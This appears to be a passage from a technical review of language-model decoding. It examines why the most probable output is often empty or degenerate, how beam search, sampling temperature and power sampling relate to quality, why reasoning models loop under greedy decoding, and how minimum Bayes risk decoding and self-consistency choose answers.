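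**Label smoothing.** Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, removed every empty text from their training data, but a beam of 512 still returned empty translations for about half of their German–English test sentences. Label smoothing was partly responsible. It reserves some probability for other tokens, which lowered the average token score in human translations from −0.40 to −0.51. A 20-token translation therefore scored about −8.0 without smoothing and −10.2 with it, while the empty output scored −8.9 and −9.4, so the empty output scored higher only with smoothing. But turning smoothing off only reduced the share of empty translations from 52.5% to 43.0%, so smoothing can't be the main cause.

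The end token had a larger effect. Sentences of every length end with the same token, so when the right length for a translation is uncertain, the model gives some probability to stopping at lengths it never saw in training, including zero. When Shi and colleagues used a separate end token for each length, the empty output's score fell to −30.7 and the share of empty translations fell to 2.5%. The remaining translations were still short, with about three-quarters as many tokens as the human translations. The test covered only 200 sentences per language direction.

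**Noisy training data.** In Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used to train translation models, 0.39% of the 1.9 million German–English pairs have German text but no English text. According to the thesis, an empty output with that probability is more likely than any single good translation when there are more than about 256 equally likely good ones, and eight choices between two wordings are enough to produce 256.

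Copied source sentences work the same way. When Ott and colleagues replaced 1% of the examples in clean training data with copies, the BLEU score with a beam of 20 fell by 3.3 points. Without the added copies, wider beams improved translations. They pointed out in 2018 that even a model that matches its data perfectly might return a copy, if no single good translation is as probable as copying.

Probability may be diluted across the many possible wordings of a good output. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of decoding methods, describes the view that the most probable outputs hold so little probability that small estimation errors decide which one comes first. Eikema (2024), in *The Effect of Generalisation on the Inadequacy of the Mode*, argues that some of this spread results from handling unfamiliar prompts. A model has seen no answers to a new prompt, so it has to draw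 on answers to prompts that look similar, including some that need different answers. Eikema offers this as a hypothesis, without experiments.

Models spread their probability over more varied wordings than people use. Ott and colleagues compared pairs of French translations of the same sentence using BLEU, which is higher when two texts share more wording. Pairs of human translations scored 44.5, and pairs sampled randomly from the model scored 28.6. For German, the scores were 32.1 and 24.2.

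| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training one token at a time | Long outputs suffer most, and the bias shrinks with more data and capacity |
| Label smoothing and the end token | Empty modes occur even if the training data has no empty texts, and changing the end token removes them |
| Noisy training data | Bad modes resemble the noise, and only cleaner data removes them |
| Dilution | Bad modes are most common on prompts with many good answers, whatever their length |

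### Which explanations fit the evidence?

Yoshida and colleagues found that empty modes became more common for longer sentences on the translation model, even though the probability of an empty output fell slightly, from about 10 in 100,000 for the shortest sentences to 9 in 100,000 for the longest. On the LLaMA models, empty modes also became more common as the expected answer got longer, while the probability of an empty output fell or barely changed. These results are evidence against the idea that models stop immediately because long inputs confuse them, since the probability of an empty output would then rise with the length of the input.

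The good outputs must therefore have lost probability much faster. At Shi and colleagues' average log-probability of about −0.5 per token, 20 extra tokens make a translation about 22,000 times less probable. To remain less probable than the translation, the empty output would have to lose probability just as fast.

This result fits both dilution and token-by-token training, because a good output loses probability with every token under either explanation. The Declaration of Independence is better evidence for dilution, because its 151 tokens had a higher probability than the empty output. But Sountsov and Sarawagi would also expect a prompt with only one right answer to be less affected, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

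The clearest sign of noisy data in a language model is Alpaca's placeholder tag. It appears 28 times in the 52,000 training examples, or 0.05%, but it was the most probable output for 4.6% of the prompts. The model must have learned this string from the data, because neither a bias towards short outputs nor a badly handled end token would produce it.

Shi and colleagues still got empty translations after training on data with no empty texts, so noise isn't the only cause. The thesis responds that removing empty texts still leaves truncated translations. One Europarl pair translates a German phrase meaning "And the lyrics continue:" as just "And". If some translations stop after one word, a model can reasonably assign a small probability to an empty one. This defence doesn't work for the story model, which had a much cleaner training set. Yoshida and colleagues accept that its empty modes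 are model errors, probably left over from GPT-2's original training.

Their argument therefore shows that a bad mode doesn't prove a model error, though these models may still have errors. The thesis recommends measuring those errors by comparing the length and word statistics of random draws from the model, instead of the mode, with those of human texts. When Eikema and Aziz did this for translation models, they found far smaller errors than the empty modes would suggest.

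### The best output of a given length

If the empty output is removed, the next-best one might be just as bad. To find out, Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable output of an exact length. They stopped at 12 tokens because this search takes much more work than finding the most probable output of any length. For example, a five-token opening can be dropped from a search for 12-token outputs only if it is already less probable than the best 12-token output found so far, which is rare.

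One of the inputs was a Chinese headline about bombings at tourist sites in Thailand that killed four people:

| Length | Score | Most probable translation |
|---|---|---|
| Any | −7.91 | (empty) |
| 4 tokens | −9.22 | Four people died |
| 8 tokens | −10.37 | In Thailand, four people died. |
| 10 tokens | −10.63 | A bomb blast in Thailand killed four people. |
| 12 tokens | −9.60 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. |

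The 12-token translation is the best of these, and the empty output is only about five times as probable. In a random sample of ten sentences whose most probable translation was empty, the most probable 12-token translation was grammatical for eight. For the story model, a random sample of 30 outputs, each the most probable at a fixed length, were all grammatical and relevant.

None of these modes repeats a word over and over, although beam search outputs often do. Once a text has repeated "cat" 20 times, another "cat" is almost certain, but the end token becomes less probable with each repetition. A search that considers only the next few tokens can therefore get stuck repeating a word, even though the complete output, which must include the end token, won't score highly.

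These results rule out the idea that the models score nonsense above sensible text in general. But the paper's claim that there are no defects besides the empty outputs is too strong. For a sentence about a steelworks in Port Talbot, the highest-scoring ten-token translation was "Chargé d'affaires a.i.", a diplomatic title unrelated to the source. It presumably comes from official documents in the training data, and is the kind of fixed phrase we would expect from the noise argument. Twelve tokens is also too short to show what happens in longer texts, where probability is spread over more good outputs.

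On LLaMA-7B, fixing the length would not have been enough, because copied prompts and LaTeX fragments come in many lengths. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained a classifier to estimate, from a partial output, the chance that the finished text would be good. They added the logarithm of this estimate to the score that beam search uses:

$$\text{guided score}(y_{1:t}) = \log P(y_{1:t} \mid x) + \log P(\text{good} \mid y_{1:t})$$

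On 248 instructions, human raters preferred the guided output 55.0% of the time and the ordinary beam search output 30.5% of the time. When ordinary beam search also produced some text, a separate model that rates answers scored the guided output higher 59.9% of the time and lower 19% of the time, so the gain did not come only from avoiding empty outputs. The rating model had also labelled the classifier's training examples, so the human preferences are the stronger evidence. The experiment shows that beam search can find good outputs on LLaMA if guided away from bad ones, but not how close those outputs come to the highest probability the model assigns to any output.

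### Has anyone repeated this on newer models?

Nobody appears to have published the exact modes of a newer general-purpose model. Zenn and Geiping tested more recent models in 2026, but with approximate methods. Best-of-N typically reached the highest scores of these, but it would rarely find an empty mode because random samples are seldom empty.

Talwar and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B towards its power distribution and got overly short outputs, which suggests that very short outputs still score highest on some newer base models. The instruction-tuned version did not have this problem, a difference similar to the one between LLaMA and its fine-tuned versions.

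An empty reply is less likely to be the mode for fine-tuned assistants, because they give it less probability and spread the rest over fewer wordings. The branching factor in *LLM Probability Concentration* measures this spread. Suppose all plausible replies were equally likely and an empty reply had a probability of 1 in 400,000, as on Guanaco. The empty reply would then be more probable than any reply longer than about 19 tokens at a branching factor of 2, or about 71 tokens at 1.2. In practice some replies are more probable than others, so these lengths would be greater. But current assistants often write hundreds or thousands of tokens, and at that length a short bad output could easily be the mode.

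For an assistant, the most probable output might be a refusal. Refusals tend to have fixed wording, so according to the thesis, one could be the most probable output even if the model has only a 1% chance of refusing. Finding out how often this happens would require exact search, but testing for empty outputs is much easier. A single run of the model on the prompt gives the probability that the first token is the end token, which is the probability of an empty reply. If that is higher than the probability of the whole greedy reply, greedy decoding has missed the most probable output.

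## Does a higher-scoring output tend to be a better or more correct one?

A language model's higher-scoring answers are usually more likely to be correct when the answers are to different prompts. But a decoder has to choose among several answers to the same prompt, and there a higher score is not a reliable sign of a better answer. Translation researchers were the first to notice the problem, when wider beams found higher-scoring translations that were often worse.

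### Wider beams and worse translations

In the statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones, a wider beam usually gave higher-scoring, better translations. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, found that this didn't hold for neural models. Quality improved as the beam widened, peaked at a width between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, and then fell. It fell mainly because wider beams returned shorter translations, and the fall was steeper without length normalisation.

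Other researchers found that translation quality peaks at a much smaller beam width. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (2017), BLEU rose from 20.66 with greedy decoding to 21.55 with a beam width of three, but very large beams did worse. Yang, Huang and Ma report in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) that widths above five hurt translation. They also improved length-normalised beam search by 0.9 BLEU points by changing only when the search stops, so the stopping rule may explain some of the differences between studies. Wide beams do no harm in grammar correction, where a sentence has only a few good answers.

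Wider beams can also make a model copy the source sentence more often instead of translating it. Ott and colleagues found that an English–French model did this 2.6% of the time with greedy decoding, 2.9% with a beam of 5, 3.2% with a beam of 10 and 3.5% with a beam of 20.

Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, found that on three text-generation tasks, wider beams increasingly returned outputs with a very improbable token near the start and probable tokens after it. This pattern covers both short outputs and copies. Suppose a copy starts with a token of probability 0.02 and continues with 19 tokens of probability 0.98 each, for a total probability of 0.0136. A real translation with 20 tokens of probability 0.8 each has a total of 0.0115. A narrow beam would probably drop the copy at the first step, but a wide one can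 keep and return it.

Outputs with this pattern tended to get lower quality ratings than less probable outputs without it. When Cohen and Beck stopped beam search from choosing tokens far less probable than the best one available, wider beams no longer reduced quality.

### Human ratings peak at a middling score

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to rate 100 GPT-2 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of scores. The ratings rose with the score up to about −58 and then fell, a decline they call the "likelihood trap". For the study's 30-token texts, a score of −58 is a geometric mean probability of about 14% per token.

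One prompt was about the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team. A continuation with a score of −74 discussed the team sensibly, while one with a score of −14 soon began repeating the prompt. The texts had a fixed length, so a preference for short outputs can't explain the result.

For one prompt, 99.5% of random samples scored below the point where quality peaks. Someone who only sampled from the model would therefore mostly see quality rise with the score. A decoder that searches for high scores is much more likely to reach the scores above that point, where quality falls.

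The exact position of the peak is uncertain because each point on the curve averages only five texts. The curve also mixes different prompts, so part of the rise may come from prompts that were easier to continue.

The same study tested a sampler that rejects texts scoring above the point where quality peaked, then samples from the power distribution over the rest, favouring high-scoring texts. In more than 38,000 ratings of nearly 10,000 texts, it did poorly compared with temperature, top-k and top-p sampling, and top-p did best when quality mattered more than variety. Excluding texts above the peak was therefore not enough to make the whole-text score a good guide to quality.

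### Does beam search work by spreading information evenly?

Beam search usually gives better translations than exact search, even though it often misses the mode. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, asked what else beam search might be optimising. Their answer uses surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token. They subtract a penalty from an output's score whenever a token is more surprising than the best one available:

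$$\log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \left(u_t - u_t^{\min}\right)^2$$

Here $u_t$ is the surprisal of the token chosen at step $t$, and $u_t^{\min}$ is the surprisal of the most probable token at that step. The best output is the mode when $\lambda = 0$ and becomes the greedy output as $\lambda$ grows without limit. Meister and colleagues prove that a similar penalty on sets of $k$ outputs gives beam search.

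In the toy model from earlier, the mode ab starts with a token of probability 0.40 when one of 0.60 is available. Its penalty is $\lambda(\ln 0.60 - \ln 0.40)^2$, or about $0.16\lambda$, and the greedy output ba has no penalty. Once $\lambda$ is above about 1.5, ba scores higher than ab. An empty output has a much larger penalty, about $61\lambda$ if the end token has a probability of 1/5,000 at the first step and the most probable token has one half.

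Meister and colleagues connect this to the uniform information density hypothesis from cognitive science, which is that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence, within the limits of grammar. The word "that" is optional in "How big is the family that you cook for?" Including it signals that a clause is coming, so "you" doesn't have to convey both the start of the clause and part of its content.

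Their translation experiments fit the proposal. Translations with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores, and exact search with the penalty did about as well as beam search. Their penalties also reduced the harm from wide beams.

The mathematical result holds, but its connection to even information is weaker. The penalty keeps tokens close to the most probable choice, which doesn't necessarily make surprisal even. The most probable token gets no penalty, however surprising it is. Evenness also can't be sufficient for good text, because text that repeats itself endlessly has very even surprisal.

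Cohen and Beck's experiment supports the idea that beam search benefits from staying close to the most probable tokens. Nobody appears to have tested on current language models whether this is because it spreads information more evenly.

### The task matters

*Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) compared scores with quality on several tasks. One task was to extract facts from text in a fixed format, with test data from the same source as the training data. Most outputs on this task matched the correct answer exactly, and searching for high-scoring outputs worked well.

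In translation, outputs with higher scores tended to have lower BLEU, with a correlation of −0.56 for beam search and −0.52 for greedy decoding. Part of this may be an artefact if the correlation was calculated from scores relative to the human translation's score, which is the scale used in the paper's main plot. On that scale, an output identical to the human translation has a score of zero and a perfect BLEU. Any output with a higher score must differ from the human translation, so its BLEU is usually lower.

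Among the top five beam candidates for a single sentence, higher-scoring translations tended to be better mainly when the final output was good. When the task was to generate insoluble proteins, higher-scoring candidates tended to be worse. The model had learned to imitate known proteins, so its training didn't favour insolubility.

In a test on questions about sport, average scores rose with accuracy across prompting methods, but within each method an answer's score was only weakly related to its correctness. A language model with 530 billion parameters reached 83% accuracy when asked for step-by-step reasoning, 57.3% with worked examples alone and 38.9% with neither. The average log-probabilities followed the same order, at −0.067, −0.17 and −2.472. Within each method, the correlation between score and correctness was 0.07 to 0.11.

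### Four comparisons on newer models

Zenn and Geiping made the most thorough study of the question in June 2026. They tested 14 models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, the largest with about eight billion parameters. The eight decoders were:

- four that adjust one token at a time: low temperature, top-k, top-p, and a method that removes all tokens below a fixed probability
- two that look for the mode: beam search and best-of-N by score
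- two power samplers: scalable power sampling and Power-SMC

The six benchmarks covered competition maths (MATH500), graduate-level science (GPQA), academic subjects (MMLU), medicine (MedQA), programming (HumanEval) and following formatting instructions (IFEval). Each used at most 500 prompts. Zenn and Geiping measured the link between score and correctness in four ways:

| What they compared | Did higher scores go with more correct answers? |
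|---|---|
| Answers to different prompts | Usually, and most strongly on MATH500 |
| Settings of one decoder | About as often as not |
| Different decoders | Often on MATH500, inconsistently elsewhere |
| Answers to the same prompt | Not on average, except on MATH500 |

For each model, decoder and benchmark, one study sorted the answers to different prompts by score into ten equal-sized groups and compared each group's average score with its accuracy. The correlation was nearly perfect for one model on MATH500 and positive but weaker on most other benchmarks. On IFEval, base models, which have not been trained as assistants, often showed a strong negative correlation, while assistant versions showed a small positive one.

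Grouping makes these correlations look stronger than they are for individual answers. If accuracy rose linearly with the score from 45% in the lowest group to 55% in the highest, the correlation would be 1, but the score would hardly help identify wrong answers. Zenn and Geiping still found the general pattern when they used a rank correlation on ungrouped answers.

The correlation was also stronger where the model was more accurate. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* found a similar pattern in 15 chat models answering multiple-choice questions. The models' probabilities didn't match their accuracy, but among models that did well, wrong answers tended to have lower probabilities than correct ones.

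Changing a decoder's setting, such as lowering the temperature or drawing more samples, could almost always raise the scores, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No setting worked best across models and benchmarks.

Zenn and Geiping compared each decoder, at its best setting, with sampling at a temperature of 1/4. Many decoders found answers that were both more probable and more accurate, especially on MATH500, but none reliably beat the low-temperature baseline on every benchmark. The power samplers consistently produced higher-scoring outputs, though these were not always more accurate. The token-by-token methods were often more accurate even though their outputs had lower scores.

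Beam search often did badly, but it was a weak test of mode-seeking because it used at most three beams and a length-normalised score. Its outputs were also much longer than those of the other decoders. When Zenn and Geiping switched to the average score per token, many of its results changed from "less probable and less accurate" to "more probable and less accurate". Beam search was finding high values of the score it was built to maximise, although its answers were still often wrong.

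Best-of-N is a better test because it ranked answers by raw score. On Qwen3 models, neither best-of-N nor the power samplers were consistently more accurate. The paper is inconsistent about which method found more probable answers. One appendix reports that best-of-N typically reached the highest scores, but another reports that its answers were typically less probable than the power samplers' answers.

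To compare answers to the same prompt, the researchers sampled 32 for each prompt at a temperature of 1/4 and checked whether the correct ones had higher scores. The correlations between score and correctness were spread evenly around zero, except on MATH500, where they were positive on average. They also tended to be more positive on prompts the model usually answered correctly.

Self-consistency chooses an answer by majority vote. Giving more weight to votes from higher-scoring answers mostly made it less accurate than counting every vote equally. Running self-consistency on power samples mostly helped on MATH500 and hurt on GPQA and MMLU.

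Answers drawn at such a low temperature can be very similar, which leaves less to choose between. The score may be more useful when the answers vary more, and in Huang and colleagues' tests, picking the highest-scoring of N answers often beat greedy decoding.

Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, reports a similar result within a single answer. Fan sampled different next passages from the same point in a solution and estimated how often each led to a correct final answer. A passage counted as good if it did so at least 60% of the time and bad if it did so at most 20% of the time. On four models, average log-probability was no better than chance at telling them apart, with the good passage scoring higher than the bad one in only 45% to 51% of pairs.

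All of Zenn and Geiping's main results come from models that answer without a long reasoning phase and within a limit of 3,072 tokens. When they turned reasoning on for Qwen3, many answers reached the limit before finishing. The study therefore provides little evidence about today's reasoning models.

Zenn and Geiping's ICML 2026 conference abstract is more favourable to power sampling. In it, they report that power samplers often produce more likely and more correct answers than low-temperature sampling does, while mode-seeking methods often produce more likely but less correct ones. The conference abstract is undated, so it is unclear which version came later. The detailed results support the more cautious version, because power sampling has a clear advantage mainly on MATH500.

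### Why the comparisons disagree

Suppose a test has two prompts. Answers to the easy one score around −5, and 90% are correct. Answers to the hard one score around −50, and 20% are correct. When the answers are pooled, high scores predict correctness very well.

Now suppose that, for each prompt, the correct and incorrect answers have the same range of scores. Picking the highest-scoring of ten answers then gives an average accuracy of 55%, the same as picking one at random. A user can't use the scores to choose among answers to the same prompt, but could still use them to identify the easier prompt and decide which answers most need checking.

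The effect of sharpening depends on the comparison within a prompt. Let $f(y)$ be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Zenn and Geiping show that, as the power $\alpha$ rises, the accuracy of samples from the power distribution $\pi_\alpha$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[f(y)] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\big(f(y),\, \log P(y \mid x)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the covariance between correctness and score among answers to one prompt. A slightly higher power makes the samples more accurate if this covariance is positive and less accurate if it is negative. In the toy model, if ab is the correct answer, raising the power from 1 to 1.1 increases accuracy from 40.0% to 40.7%. If bb is correct, the same change lowers accuracy from 28.8% to 28.4%.

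This explains how power sampling can help on MATH500 without helping everywhere. Prompts that a model usually gets wrong tend to have weaker correlations between score and correctness, so sharpening should help less on hard tests. That would fit the AIME replication, in which power sampling had no clear advantage over greedy decoding. The formula is exact only for the power distribution, which practical samplers approximate.

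### Why reasoning models loop under greedy decoding

Reasoning models, which write a long chain of steps before they answer, often get stuck repeating the same text with greedy decoding or a low temperature. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues measured how often this happens on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. They took 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same string of 30 consecutive units of text (a 30-gram) appeared at least 20 times.

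Every reasoning model tested looped at low temperatures, and looping became less common as the temperature rose. Larger models looped less. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs looped in 76% of low-temperature responses, while the 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37%.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", and the student can loop much more often than the teacher. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in only 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop just as rarely, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

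They studied two possible mechanisms by training small models to find paths through a graph. In the first task, a start node leads to a hub with five branches, and the model has to reach the end of a particular branch. In the training examples, each step moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returns to the start with probability 0.3.

Returning to the start is easy to learn, but picking the right branch at the hub is hard. A model that can't tell the branches apart does best in training by dividing the 0.7 probability evenly among them, which gives each branch 0.14. Returning to the start still has a probability of 0.3, so greedy decoding goes back every time it reaches the hub. The trained model behaved much like this, reaching the goal only 5.48% of the time with greedy decoding, while choosing a branch at random would succeed 20% of the time.

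In this simplified case, looping is a search error. Each trip from the start to the hub and back multiplies the output's probability by 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the most probable complete path goes straight down one branch. Greedy decoding misses it because the most probable single step from the hub is back to the start. The most probable path would still be a guess, since all five branches are equally probable.

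The second mechanism needs only small errors in the model's probabilities. In another version of the task, each training path follows a random branch from the hub, returns if the branch is wrong, and repeats the random choice. A perfect model would give each branch a probability of 20% every time. The trained model gave some branches slightly more, and its most probable branch stayed the same on about 80% of consecutive visits to the hub. Greedy decoding therefore kept returning to the same branches and succeeded only 44% of the time, while sampling succeeded about 99% of the time at every positive temperature tested.

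Once a loop starts, repetition also reinforces itself. In the graph task, adding endless loops to just 0.1% of the training examples produced this effect.

Graph tasks are much simpler than real reasoning, but one example from AIME fits the first mechanism. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating that each two-letter word in a problem was a sorted pair of letters. QwQ-32B, also with greedy decoding, made substantial progress when it continued from just before the loop.

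### What greedy decoding costs, and what temperature fixes

Looping can make greedy decoding much less accurate. On 300 maths problems, Fan measured an accuracy of 0.617 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with greedy decoding and 0.733 at a temperature of 0.6. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the figures were 0.127 and 0.315.

The first model reached the length limit before finishing its answer in 92% of its greedy failures. More than half of those answers became correct when Fan interrupted the model at a suitable point and forced it to answer, so it had often done enough work to answer correctly but hadn't stopped.

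Some models do at least as well with greedy decoding as with sampling. Fan's results imply that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which doesn't write long chains of reasoning, gets 54% to 57% on MATH500 with greedy decoding, compared with 51.5% at a temperature of 0.6. So we can't conclude from the drop on the reasoning model that probable tokens are generally bad choices.

Pipis and colleagues report that most developers recommend a temperature high enough to avoid looping, and give DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both from early 2025, as examples. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google APIs currently set the temperature to 1.0 by default, which also avoids greedy decoding, but we can't infer the developers' reasons from the default alone.

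A higher temperature reduces looping without correcting what the model has learned. In a version of the first graph task where the training paths sometimes went down wrong branches, the model's paths at a temperature of one averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect model. Changing the training data worked better in the second task. When the training paths were slightly more likely to take unvisited branches, greedy decoding stopped revisiting branches and reached the goal every time.

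## Is a decoded output the model's considered judgement?

A decoded output is one of many texts the model could have produced. It reliably shows the model's judgement only if most of the others give the same answer. That is common with short factual answers, but less common when the answer has many possible wordings or the model reasons at length first. "The model's judgement" can also be defined in several ways, which sometimes give different answers to the same prompt.

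### Four meanings of "judgement"

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y. The model has one way of writing X, with probability 0.20, and sixteen ways of writing Y, each with probability 0.05. The mode is the string for X, which is four times as probable as any other string. But the sixteen strings for Y have a total probability of 0.80, so random sampling produces Y four times out of five on average.

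| Meaning | How to find it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| The most probable string | Compare the scores of whole outputs | X |
| The most probable answer | Add up the probabilities of all outputs that give the same answer | Y |
| The choice with the highest expected utility | Work out how well each choice would do on average | Depends on what each mistake costs |
| The answer after reasoning | Let the model reason, then read its answer | Depends on the reasoning |

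Expected utility can favour the less probable answer. Suppose Y means that a mushroom is edible and X that it is poisonous. Calling a poisonous mushroom edible carries a loss of 100, and calling an edible one poisonous carries a loss of 1. If we treat the model's probabilities, 0.80 for Y and 0.20 for X, as the chances that each answer is right, the expected loss is 0.20 × 100 = 20 for answering Y and 0.80 × 1 = 0.80 for answering X. X is the better choice, even though the model usually answers Y.

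That calculation takes the probabilities at face value. Aboulalaâ warns that a token probability of 0.7 is an estimated frequency of that token, not a degree of belief in a statement.

Greedy decoding takes none of these four things into account because it never compares whole outputs. A reasoning model with greedy decoding does reason before answering, but nothing checks its answer against the ones that other reasoning would have led to.

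In the example, greedy decoding could return either answer. If all seventeen strings start with different tokens, the first token of X has probability 0.20 and the others have 0.05 each, so greedy decoding returns X. If the sixteen strings for Y all start with "The" and X does not, "The" has probability 0.80 and greedy decoding returns Y. The whole strings have the same probabilities in both cases, and only their opening words differ.

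The same ten random draws can give either answer, depending on how we choose among them. They include X at least once 89% of the time, and choosing the highest-scoring draw then returns X. But Y has a majority of the ten draws 97% of the time, so a majority vote usually returns Y. Sampling from the power distribution, which penalises answers with many wordings, returns X 94% of the time at power 4.

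### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the output with the highest expected utility. It needs a utility function $u(y, h)$, which measures how good a candidate $h$ would be if $y$ were the right output. For translation, this is usually a measure of similarity between two texts. The rule, and the approximation that Eikema and Aziz use, are

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[u(y,h)\big] \;\approx\; \arg\max_{h \in \{y_1,\dots,y_S\}} \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y_s, h)$$

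The approximation uses the same random draws as candidates and as stand-ins for the right output:

1. Take $S$ random draws from the model.
2. Compare each draw with all of them and average the results.
3. Return the draw with the highest average.

This takes $S^2$ comparisons, or 900 for 30 draws.

Choosing the mode is the special case of maximising expected utility in which the utility is 1 if two outputs are identical and 0 otherwise, because a candidate's expected utility is then just its probability. In the example, the string for X scores 0.20 and each string for Y scores 0.05. If the utility is instead 1 whenever two outputs give the same answer, X still scores 0.20 but every string for Y scores 0.80. Anyone who reads the mode as the model's judgement is therefore treating only an exact match as correct, which makes little sense for translation, where a sentence has many good versions.

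MBR decoding also protects against empty outputs. If 1,000 draws are all different and one is empty, the empty one is as frequent as any other, but its average similarity to the rest is low because it resembles none of them.

Eikema and Aziz tested the method with 30 draws per sentence on their German, Nepali and Sinhala translation models. They measured quality with METEOR, which scores a translation by its similarity to a human one and, unlike BLEU, is designed to work on single sentences. The last column below gives the score when the best of the 30 draws is chosen using the human translation.

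| Test set | Average draw | Beam search | MBR | Best of 30 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 20.5 | 34.9 | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| German–English | 26.6 | 39.4 | 37.3 | 41.0 |
| English–Nepali | 30.6 | 31.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Nepali–English | 12.8 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 20.1 |
| English–Sinhala | 30.3 | 30.3 | 34.8 | 36.8 |
| Sinhala–English | 13.7 | 18.4 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

MBR decoding scored much higher than an average sample, but beam search beat it on four of the six test sets. On German, which had by far the most training data, beam search averaged 37.1 and MBR 34.4. On Nepali and Sinhala, MBR averaged 26.0 and beam search 24.3. The paper describes MBR as consistently better on these two languages, but on the test sets it scored higher only for translation out of English.

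Two details weaken the result further. METEOR was both the utility and the final measure of quality, which favours MBR. Also, with models trained using label smoothing, as is common, beam search averaged 25.9 on the Nepali and Sinhala test sets, almost equal to MBR on the unsmoothed models.

The last column shows that the best of the 30 draws beat beam search on every test set. The draws therefore contained good translations, but MBR often failed to pick them. Eikema and Aziz suggest that more draws might close the gap on German.

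### MBR decoding since then

The method depends heavily on the utility function. A particularly good one for programs is whether two of them give the same result when run. Shi, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution*, assumed that a code model spreads its probability over many programs that do the same thing. They sampled 25 programs per problem from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, and ran each on a test input. Without using the correct result, they then chose the program whose result matched the most others.

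On Spider, a set of questions to translate into database queries, this raised accuracy from 50.8% with greedy decoding to 63.6%. The 25 programs came from different prompts, each containing three worked examples. Decoding all 25 greedily and applying the same agreement rule gave 62.1%, so most of the gain came from combining programs across prompts, not from random sampling. This result also shows that the greedy output can change with the worked examples, which is a reason not to treat any single greedy output as settled.

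Recent papers apply MBR decoding to tasks other than translation, including speech recognition (*Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automatic Speech Recognition*, 2025) and marking the mistakes in machine translations (*Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, 2025). *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2025) and *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2026) present newer variants of the method.

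Some methods don't require the output to be one of the draws. *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty* (2026) converts each response into a structure suited to the task and computes the best response in that structure. For example, if three draws estimate a quantity as 10, 12 and 20, and the penalty for an error is its square, the best choice is their mean, 14, which no draw gave. The paper reports better results than other decoders and than MBR on raw text. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) builds a new correction from several candidates, whereas MBR would have to pick one of them.

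### Adding up over reasoning paths

When a model reasons before it answers, each output consists of a reasoning trace $z$ and a final answer $a$. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the total probability of an answer as a sum over all the traces that lead to it:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_z P(z, a \mid x)$$

One output shows only one trace, and the answer's probability after that trace can be very different from its total probability across all traces. Suppose 40% of traces lead to X and 60% to Y, and by the end of each trace the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. X will look nearly certain in an output that ends in X, but its total probability is only about 0.40.

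Self-consistency estimates these totals. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, where they sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took a majority vote on the final answers. This is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 when two outputs have the same final answer and 0 otherwise.

One question was how far Henry biked between his two stops on a 60-mile trip, if he stopped first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. Greedy decoding on PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, subtracted 20 from 60 and gave 40 miles. Two sampled outputs reached the correct answer of 25 by different routes. A search for the most probable string treats these two outputs as separate candidates, but a vote over final answers counts both toward 25.

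On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. In tests on a GPT-3 model, picking the most probable sampled output helped much less. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) also found that voting did significantly better than choosing by log-likelihood. Its explanation is that there are many ways to get a question wrong but usually very few to get it right, so wrong answers split the vote.

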